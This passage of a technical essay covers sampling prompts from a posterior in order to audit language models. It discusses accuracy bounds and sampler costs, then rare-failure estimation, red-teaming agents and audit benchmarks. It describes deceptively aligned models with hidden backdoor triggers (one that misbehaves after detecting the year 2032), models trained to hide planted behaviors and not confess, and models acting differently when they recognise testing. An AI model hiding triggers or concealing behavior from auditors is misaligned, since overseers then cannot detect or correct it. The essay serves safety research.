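The first average is the evidence lower bound from the section on trained samplers, and the second is an upper bound, because a KL divergence is never negative. When we subtract the first from the second, log p(y) cancels and leaves the sum of the two divergences, so we can compute that sum without knowing p(y).

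In the two-word prompt example from the section on sequential Monte Carlo, p(y) was 0.0133, so its natural logarithm was −4.32. If the sampler draws from the prior, the lower bound on ln p(y) is −6.24 and the upper bound is −2.32. The gap of 3.92 is the sum of a reverse KL of 1.92 and a forward KL of 2.00.

For sequential Monte Carlo with K particles, the lower bound uses the logarithm of the run's estimate of p(y). For the upper bound, the researcher places one exact sample among the particles and makes sure that at least one copy of it survives every resampling step. The gap between the bounds then equals the sum of the two divergences for the full record of a run, including the discarded particles. The returned prompt is only part of that record, and dropping information can't increase a KL divergence, so the sum of the divergences for the returned prompt is at most the gap. A small gap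 therefore proves that the sampling is nearly exact, but a large gap doesn't prove that it is inaccurate.

Zhao and colleagues used this method to show that learned twists give near-exact samples of toxic stories. With more particles, the upper and lower bounds tightened until they almost met.

They also used p(y) to measure both divergences for single draws, and the infilling results show why a test needs both. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, had a better reverse KL than contrastive twists (19.4 against 23.9) but a worse forward KL (14.1 against 8.9). A typical exact sample was about 1.3 million times less probable under PPO than under the posterior, compared with about 7,000 times for the twists. Someone who looked only at each sampler's own texts would have preferred PPO, even though it had dropped much of the distribution.

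The upper bound and the forward KL both need exact samples, which are available without extra computation only for replies that the model has just generated. A sampler that passes these checks can still fail on replies that the model rarely gives. Also, if a sampler misses a group of prompts with 10% of the posterior probability, a single exact sample has a 90% chance of falling outside that group and leaving the failure undetected.

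The model's own answers would also allow a test of BayesPrompt that takes little compute. Nando Tezoh and colleagues compared their sampled prompts with human questions, using the dataset's reference answers as targets, but those questions are not exact posterior samples under their model. If they instead drew questions from the prior, let the model answer, and ran the sampler on those answers, each original question would be an exact posterior sample for its answer. Over many such targets, correctly sampled prompts would match the original questions in both fluency and elicitation probability.

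The lower bound is useful even without exact samples, because the sampler with the highest bound has the lowest reverse KL. Xun and colleagues used a version of this to choose among candidate instructions, and it beat three other selection rules, including picking the instruction with the highest success rate. The bound doesn't measure coverage, but they found that drawing from a mixture of up to 16 good instructions improved coverage, lowering the forward KL while leaving the reverse KL about the same.

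### Weights that agree and chains that are stuck

Two common checks need no exact samples, but both can suggest that a sampler works when it doesn't. Effective sample size detects unequal importance weights. Suppose importance sampling from the prior draws "Music advice", "Music today" and "Lunch today" in the two-word example. Each has an elicitation probability of 0.001, so the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 3 out of 3. But the estimate of p(y) is 0.001, a thirteenth of the true value, because no draw began with "Weather". Zhao and colleagues use effective sample size only to decide when to resample.

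The other check compares Markov chains that begin in different places, and it is only as good as the variety of the starting points.

Zhou and Ou tested their sampler on a problem with a known answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the fourth line of Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought" and had the sampler fill in the six tokens before it. The third line fits best, but they started from the model's own suggestion, the famous first line, and a single chain never escaped it. They then ran nine chains at temperatures between 1 and 2 for 4,000 iterations, with occasional swaps between neighboring chains, and the chain at temperature 1 received the third line from a hotter one.

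If they had run several single chains from the model's own suggestion, all would probably have ended at the same wrong line. The poem was an easy case, with a gap of six tokens, and the experiment shows only that the tempered chains can find the best answer. Zhou and Ou return the most probable prompt the chain has visited, and didn't test whether the chain visits prompts in the right proportions.

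### Rare outputs with independent tokens

Wu and Hilton tested how well samplers estimate p(y) itself when it is very small. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions with independently drawn tokens, among them random hexadecimal strings, Python code tokens, capital letters after "He screamed:", and English and Spanish words. They computed reference probabilities from 2³² random inputs for each model and distribution. They picked up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method about 2¹⁶ model calls per token, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

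Two of the methods, ITGIS and MHIS, are importance samplers. ITGIS treats token positions independently, and MHIS runs Markov chains. The other two methods extrapolate from activations by running the model on ordinary inputs, fitting a distribution to its internal values or output scores, and calculating how often that distribution would produce the rare token. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's score and the highest score. The other splits the activations just before the output into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, so n runs yield n² artificial samples.

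Wu and Hilton report average squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts these into the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong. The first row uses the best single guess for all tokens, which is about as well as plain sampling can do here.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve on score differences | 11 | 12 | 12 |
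| Splitting the activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| MHIS | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling beat extrapolation on all three models. ITGIS was better on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, and Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. These results are averages, and performance varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS was off by a factor of about 3 for a prompt made of simple letter patterns and about 11 for Python tokens in capitalized style, where ITGIS did better.

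These errors make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which corrects consistent over- or underestimation and replaces estimates of zero. An auditor with a rare target has no true probabilities to fit a curve to. MHIS also ran about 1.5 times the nominal number of steps, because the budget did not count its burn-in steps.

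The experiment uses independent input tokens, so it doesn't test the hardest part of prompt inference. Under a language-model prior, broken sentences separate one good question from another, and random strings have no such barrier. The outputs were also single tokens under greedy decoding, so each input either produces the target or doesn't. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the estimates hold up for a target of many tokens or for a model that samples its replies. Wu and Hilton point out that a company could filter out a dangerous single token, and that the outputs people worry about are long.

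### How many draws importance sampling needs

A result by Chatterjee and Diaconis from 2018 connects accuracy with cost. Under mild conditions, importance sampling needs about

exp(KL(posterior ‖ q))

draws from the sampler q for an accurate estimate, and with many fewer the estimate is likely to be too low. If q is the prior, the divergence equals the posterior average of log p(y|x), minus log p(y). In the umbrella example it is 25.7, which means about 140 billion draws. Rejection sampling needs 1.1 trillion. The ratio between the two, about one eighth, is a typical elicitation probability among the posterior's prompts (their geometric mean). Importance sampling from the prior therefore helps a lot if the good prompts are themselves unreliable, and hardly at all if they almost always work.

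A better sampler reduces the exponent. In the infilling test, the rule gives about 7,000 draws per target with the contrastive twists and 130 with distributional policy gradient.

Xun and colleagues checked the rule on 4,968 samplers. They estimated each behavior's probability from 960 draws, using a slightly different formula that also divides by the sampler's success rate. Among samplers that should need fewer than 960 draws, the median estimate was only 7% too low. Most of the others underestimated the probability, and by more when they needed more draws. The best prompt-based samplers were still off by a factor of about 20 to 90 on average, and fine-tuning at its largest budget was off by a factor of four.

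### What one prompt costs

The families differ in the computation and the model access they need. Gradients are available only to someone who can run the model's weights.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one new target |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Replies | 1/p(y) prompts, each with a reply |
| Importance sampling from the prior | Probabilities | About exp(KL) prompts, each scored once |
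| Metropolis–Hastings with word proposals | Probabilities | Accepted edits needed, divided by the acceptance rate |
| Gradient-guided Metropolis–Hastings | Gradients | Chains × steps, with forward and backward passes |
| Langevin dynamics on soft tokens | Gradients | Steps, with forward and backward passes |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Probabilities | Particles × prompt length, plus training the twists |
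| Trained sampler | Replies or probabilities | One short generation, after training |

At BayesPrompt's acceptance rate of 2%, the sampler makes about 50 proposals for each accepted edit, and each proposal needs a new pass over the prompt and answer. Changing each word of a ten-word question once, one at a time, would take about 500 proposals. The chain needs at least that many to forget the draft, and could need far more to mix. Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe their settings but don't give a chain length, so the actual compute per prompt is unclear.

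Gradients improve the proposals but add a backward pass to each step. Wu and Hilton ran each chain for 3,072 steps. Because they were averaging, they could use every state after the burn-in, but neighboring states differ by at most one token. Someone who wants independent prompts and keeps only the last state of each chain would need about 3,000 forward and backward passes per prompt.

Zhou and Ou's sampler needs even more computation. For one 20-token instruction, they ran eight chains for 1,000 iterations and tried to replace every token in each iteration, for a total of 160,000 proposals. They estimate that this is about ten times slower than APE, a method in which a language model writes candidate instructions and tests them. Starting from APE's instructions, the sampler raised average accuracy on 24 small language tasks from 60.0% to 63.2%.

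Those gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from 10% to 63% on finding a word's second letter but fell from 81% to 49% on picking out the animals in a list, although the final instruction had a much higher posterior probability in both cases. The posterior was based on only six examples per task, and Zhou and Ou think the sampler fitted accidental features of them, a problem that more computation would not have fixed.

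COLD's Langevin dynamics took about 34 seconds per text on a small model. Sequential Monte Carlo with 1,000 particles and 20-token prompts generates 20,000 tokens and scores the target 1,000 times. That is little computation, but the repeated copying may leave only one or two independent prompts from the whole run. RARETRAP needed about nine replies for each successful prompt, though its prompts aren't independent either.

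A trained sampler instead does most of its computation up front. Li and colleagues' investigator first trained on a million passages, and then needs only one short generation per prompt for a new target. If training takes a million passes and a chain takes 3,000 per prompt, the trained sampler uses less computation overall after about 330 prompts. In PosteriorBench, however, a million runs produced only a rough approximation for a single behavior. No published study appears to compare all these families on the same model, targets and hardware, so the figures give orders of magnitude rather than a ranking.

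Posterior samples also elicit the target less reliably than prompts from plain GCG, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues recommend when reliability matters most. In the umbrella example, a tester would need about 12 replies on average to see the target from a sampled prompt, compared with one from the gibberish string. The extra replies add little compute when a Markov chain already needs thousands of passes to produce an independent prompt, but they account for most of the compute with a trained sampler, which needs very little to generate each prompt.

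## When a typical prompt is what an auditor needs, and when it is not

An exact posterior sampler returns each prompt in proportion to how often people send it multiplied by how often the model answers it with the target output. This suits a company that wants to know which everyday messages make its chatbot misbehave. But someone who suspects that a model has a hidden trigger needs a prompt that no ordinary user would type, so even this sampler will almost never return it.

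### Everyday failures and worst cases

The argument for typical prompts is based on scale. Jones and colleagues point out that an evaluation set usually holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while widely used models process billions a day, so users can encounter a behavior that testers never see. An auditor could instead optimize for the behavior, but they argue that an optimizer can find instances too rare to come up in practice, and can miss the behavior if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck.

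Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, also object that real users are unlikely to write the strings that optimizers find. Their method searches for categories of user queries, described in plain language, that lead a model to break its written character guidelines. They want categories broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to cause the failure reliably.

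The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, is more concerned with inputs that today's users don't send. It gives three reasons why a failure too rare to find by sampling can still matter. A model in use will receive far more inputs than it did in training. The inputs may change, for instance if an attacker chooses them. And a model may be deceptively aligned, behaving well when it detects signs of training and harmfully otherwise.

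In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Center gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A prior fitted to this year's messages gives almost no probability to convincing evidence of that date, but in 2032 nearly every conversation might contain some. A prior can resemble real use only for a certain period and group of users.

### One sample in a hundred billion

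Suppose ordinary prompts produce some behavior once in 10⁹ replies, and the model also has a secret trigger that always produces it but has a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰. Ordinary prompts contribute 10⁻⁹ to the normalizer, and the trigger contributes 10⁻²⁰. The trigger's share of the posterior is therefore 10⁻¹¹, or about one sample in a hundred billion. A trained sampler that wrote a thousand prompts a second would need about three years to produce the trigger once.

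This answer is sensible if the prior is right. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, ordinary prompts would produce the behavior about once a day, while a user would type the trigger by chance about once every 270 million years. But the prior is badly wrong about the person who planted the trigger, who can type it at any time.

Because an elicitation probability can't exceed 1, Bayes' rule gives

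p(x|y) ≤ p(x) / p(y).

Knowing the target can therefore raise a prompt's probability by at most a factor of 1/p(y), which is a billion here. This limit is higher for behaviors that are rarer in ordinary use. If ordinary prompts produced the behavior only once in 10²⁵ replies, the trigger would make up 99.999% of the posterior. The trigger makes up more than half of the posterior once ordinary prompts produce the behavior at a rate below the trigger's prior.

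The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives a reason to expect that harmless systems will very rarely take catastrophic actions by accident. Such actions are complex, so a system is much more likely to take them deliberately, as a deceptive one would. If so, a sample from the exact posterior is much more likely to contain the trigger when the output is a long, working plan to copy a model's weights than when it is a rude word. Even then, a sampler may struggle to find the trigger if only the complete trigger raises the elicitation probability, because partial matches won't guide the search.

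The judge also has to be extremely reliable. In the version of the example with a rate of 10⁻²⁵, a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10¹² would produce a hundred million false alarms for every appearance of the trigger. The Center acknowledges that if false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's failures, an estimate of the failure rate can't distinguish deceptive models from harmless ones.

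### Widening the prior

One remedy is to give unusual prompts more prior probability. The Alignment Research Center suggests an input distribution "wide enough" to give some probability, however small, to any input the model could receive in deployment. An auditor would then estimate how often the model behaves catastrophically under that distribution.

The auditor may not need to find the trigger. The Center illustrates this with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives a good estimate of that code's probability. The Center hopes to estimate failure rates from a model's internals in a similar way, although in Wu and Hilton's experiment the methods that searched for inputs were more accurate.

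One way to build a wide distribution is to add noise to the training inputs, which in the limit gives a uniform distribution over all inputs. A red team, a group that tries to make the model misbehave, also defines a distribution if it uses random choices to produce its test prompts. An auditor could estimate that team's chance of success even if it had never succeeded.

To see how much widening the prior can help, suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the auditor replaces the user prior with an equal mixture of user messages and random three-token strings from a 32,000-token vocabulary. There are about 3.3 × 10¹³ such strings, so the trigger's prior is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If random strings cause the behavior by accident as rarely as ordinary messages do, about one posterior sample in 65,000 is now the trigger.

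The auditor can still learn about users by giving each sampled prompt a weight equal to its user prior divided by its mixture prior. These weights restore the original proportions and never exceed 2. About half the samples are random strings, so the auditor needs about twice as many samples for the same precision.

The greater problem is that the wide part of the mixture produces its own failures. If one random string in a million causes the behavior because it confuses the model, the trigger's share falls to one in about 33 million, and the auditor has to find it among many meaningless strings. A uniform prior also gives longer triggers less probability. Each possible ten-token trigger has a prior of about 10⁻⁴⁵ under uniform strings of that length, which is much lower than many readable sentences have under a user prior. The rates under a wide prior also depend heavily on how it is built,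 as Eshra and colleagues found when they changed the model that supplied their random prompts.

Alignment Research Center concedes a related point about the uniform distribution, which must include any catastrophic inputs that exist. These may be unrealistic and make up only a small fraction of the inputs people would meet in practice. No distribution a red team can build is certain to help if a model predicts that it will receive an input the team can't produce. The Center's example is the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, which the model predicts someone will find after the model's release.

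### Tempering the posterior

The other remedy keeps the prior and raises the elicitation probability to a power b, which favors prompts that work reliably. In the trigger example, assume for simplicity that every ordinary prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁹. With b = 2, ordinary prompts have a total weight of 10⁻¹⁸ and the trigger still has 10⁻²⁰, so the trigger makes up about 1% of the samples. With b = 3, it makes up nearly all of them.

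Real elicitation probabilities vary a lot between prompts, which makes tempering less effective. If one ordinary message in a million produced the behavior once in a thousand replies and the rest never did, the average would still be 10⁻⁹. But the trigger would then make up only one sample in a hundred million at b = 2, and would reach half the samples only at b ≈ 4.7.

Pseudoprompts cause more trouble. Suppose there are also 10¹⁵ of these gibberish strings that always produce the behavior, each with a prior of 10⁻³⁰. Their combined prior is 10⁻¹⁵, a hundred thousand times the trigger's. Since the trigger and the gibberish both have an elicitation probability of 1, changing b does not change that ratio. A large b removes the ordinary messages, but almost all the remaining samples are pseudoprompts. Weakening the prior increases the ratio. With an exponent of one half on the prior, the gibberish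 outweighs a single trigger prompt by ten billion to one. Li and colleagues note that their objective becomes maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when the fluency weight is zero. The prior then has no effect, and all strings that always produce the behavior get equal weight.

Trying each prompt on an untampered copy of the model might help distinguish planted triggers from pseudoprompts, because a trigger should fail there while many pseudoprompts might still work. An outside auditor may not have such a copy, though.

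Tempering also loses the proportions that made posterior samples useful to the company. An everyday message that leads to a failure in one of every thousand replies almost disappears from the samples when b is large, even if thousands of people send it. Importance weights, which Wu and Hilton use, can restore the proportions among the prompts the tempered sampler draws, but they can't recover everyday messages it never draws.

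### Forecasting from ordinary queries

Jones and colleagues provide the best evidence that a sample of queries can reveal failures it doesn't contain. They measure the probability that each query elicits a behavior, which is informative even if none of the sampled replies shows that behavior. They then extrapolate how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

The extrapolation uses the score

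ψ = −log(−log p(y|x)).

Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ falls roughly linearly with ψ at the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in their sample and extend it to predict the top score among more queries. Under this fit, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p(y|x) for the top query by about the same factor.

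Suppose, with invented numbers, that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁵ among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude falls from 6 to 5, so the forecast multiplies it by 5/6 for each further tenfold increase in queries. That gives 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000, so the forecast highest probability among 100,000 queries is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

A test of this method used requests for 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous error because it gives a developer false confidence.

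They also forecast the chance that at least one reply contains a fixed harmful sentence when the model answers each of n queries once. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the bell curve. The chance was sometimes high even though no single query was likely to produce the sentence, because the risk was spread over many queries. Searching for the single best prompt would be a poor way to measure such a risk.

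In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives its chatbot. From a small sample of these, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability of a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answer to a multiple-choice question across a larger set. The forecast was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. The questions were synthetic, and a model may behave differently in open-ended use than when it chooses between two options.

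The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample and that the tail of elicitation probabilities is smooth. Its tests went no further than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. The method can't replace a search for triggers, because the elicitation probabilities of a thousand ordinary queries would not reveal a secret string with a probability of 1.

### Training agents to find realistic prompts

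In June 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce introduced the propensity bound (PRBO), a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet criteria written in plain language. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of the lab on a mathematics educator's website, the lab used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behavior. They targeted open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

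For a rare behavior, an agent's early prompts nearly always fail, so the rewards are all zero and it learns nothing. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that the lab therefore samples replies from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward. As *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) describes it, the proposal model shows the behavior more readily than the target model does. In its simplest form, a reply y to a prompt x earns

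S(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x),

where S is a score for how well the reply meets the criteria, p is the target model and q is the proposal model. The last two terms lower the reward for a reply that the target model would hardly ever give. If S is the logarithm of a score between 0 and 1, the average reward can't exceed the logarithm of the target model's average score. This is the same inequality that gives the evidence lower bound for trained samplers, with replies in place of prompts.

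For example, suppose the proposal model chooses evenly among 10,000 harmful replies with a perfect score. The target model gives each of them a probability of 10⁻²⁰ after one prompt and 10⁻¹² after another, so the bounds are 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling would show no harmful replies to either prompt, but the agent can tell that the second is better because its bound is a hundred million times higher.

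The agents found previously unknown behaviors, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. This shows that realistic prompts for serious failures exist and that agents can be trained to find them. However, the bound applies to the prompts the agents write, not to the messages users send. It may also be far below the true rate, so a low value doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

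### A catalogue of odd replies

WeirdChat, which Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce released in July 2026, applies automated search on a larger scale. It contains over 175,000 annotated transcripts from six open models, each a reply to a single user message. One search method uses access to the model's internals to gradually change prompts until they bring out a behavior. The other writes and tests many prompts using only the model's replies. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped similar successful prompts into patterns and sampled many more replies to estimate how often each pattern's behavior occurs.

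Some of the messages are ordinary, which is what an auditor wants. When a user tired from scrubbing the kitchen floor asked a model called Inkling for a good grout cleaner, it recommended baking soda and then made a sexual advance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury and colleagues don't yet know why. Neither prompt looks like an attack, and a tester would be unlikely to think of either.

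The rates range from 1% of replies to nearly all of them. Measuring them on fresh replies is sound, because the replies that led the search to keep a prompt would overstate its rate. But these are elicitation probabilities, and the number of people who encounter a behavior also depends on how many send a message that can elicit it. If one message in ten million fits a pattern with a 1% rate, a service that receives a billion messages a day would produce the behavior about once a day. The catalogue gives the 1% rate, but only a prior over real messages could supply the frequency of matching messages.

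Other audit tools have the same gap. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automatically generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely a chosen behavior appears in them. It reliably separated ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, but the frequencies depend on what the generator writes. *BLOOM-WILT*, an extension of Bloom, raised the average presence of self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B's replies from 51% to 100%. The model was the same in both cases, so the increase reflects the strength of the search.

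Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own audits because it deliberately searched for failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. A lower rate for another model may only mean that Anthropic didn't find a version of the scenario that would make that model fail. Anthropic also asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way if it didn't recognize that it was being tested.

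### Models with planted behaviors

Models with known hidden behaviors allow a direct test of what an audit can find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They planted each of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in some models by training on conversations that show the behavior and in others by training on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

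An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and finished with ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. It did this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second model to write many varied openings, had the target model continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, though most of the gain came from models trained on documents.

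None of these tools draws prompts from a posterior, and no published study appears to have run such a sampler on models with planted behaviors. Skapars and colleagues recovered backdoor phrases with an optimizer. The closest tool in AuditBench has the audited model write the next user message instead of a reply, which amounts to sampling from the model's own prior over prompts without any target. It did no better than ordinary chat when the agent used it one prompt at a time, but reached 53.2% when a second model supplied many varied inputs. A posterior sampler would also need a target, which in these audits is what the agent is trying to discover, though the agent could use each of its guesses as a target.

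AuditBench also shows that the choice of test prompts affects what an audit finds. One tool gave the agent summaries of long conversations that Petri, an auditing program, generates from short written instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's 106 default instructions, which mostly describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with these summaries and 17 of 64 with ordinary chat. It identified a hidden concern about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 of 64 with ordinary chat. Overall, the agent had a slightly lower success rate with the summaries (30.9%) than with ordinary chat. But an auditor who used only one of the two would have missed behaviors that were easy to find with the other.
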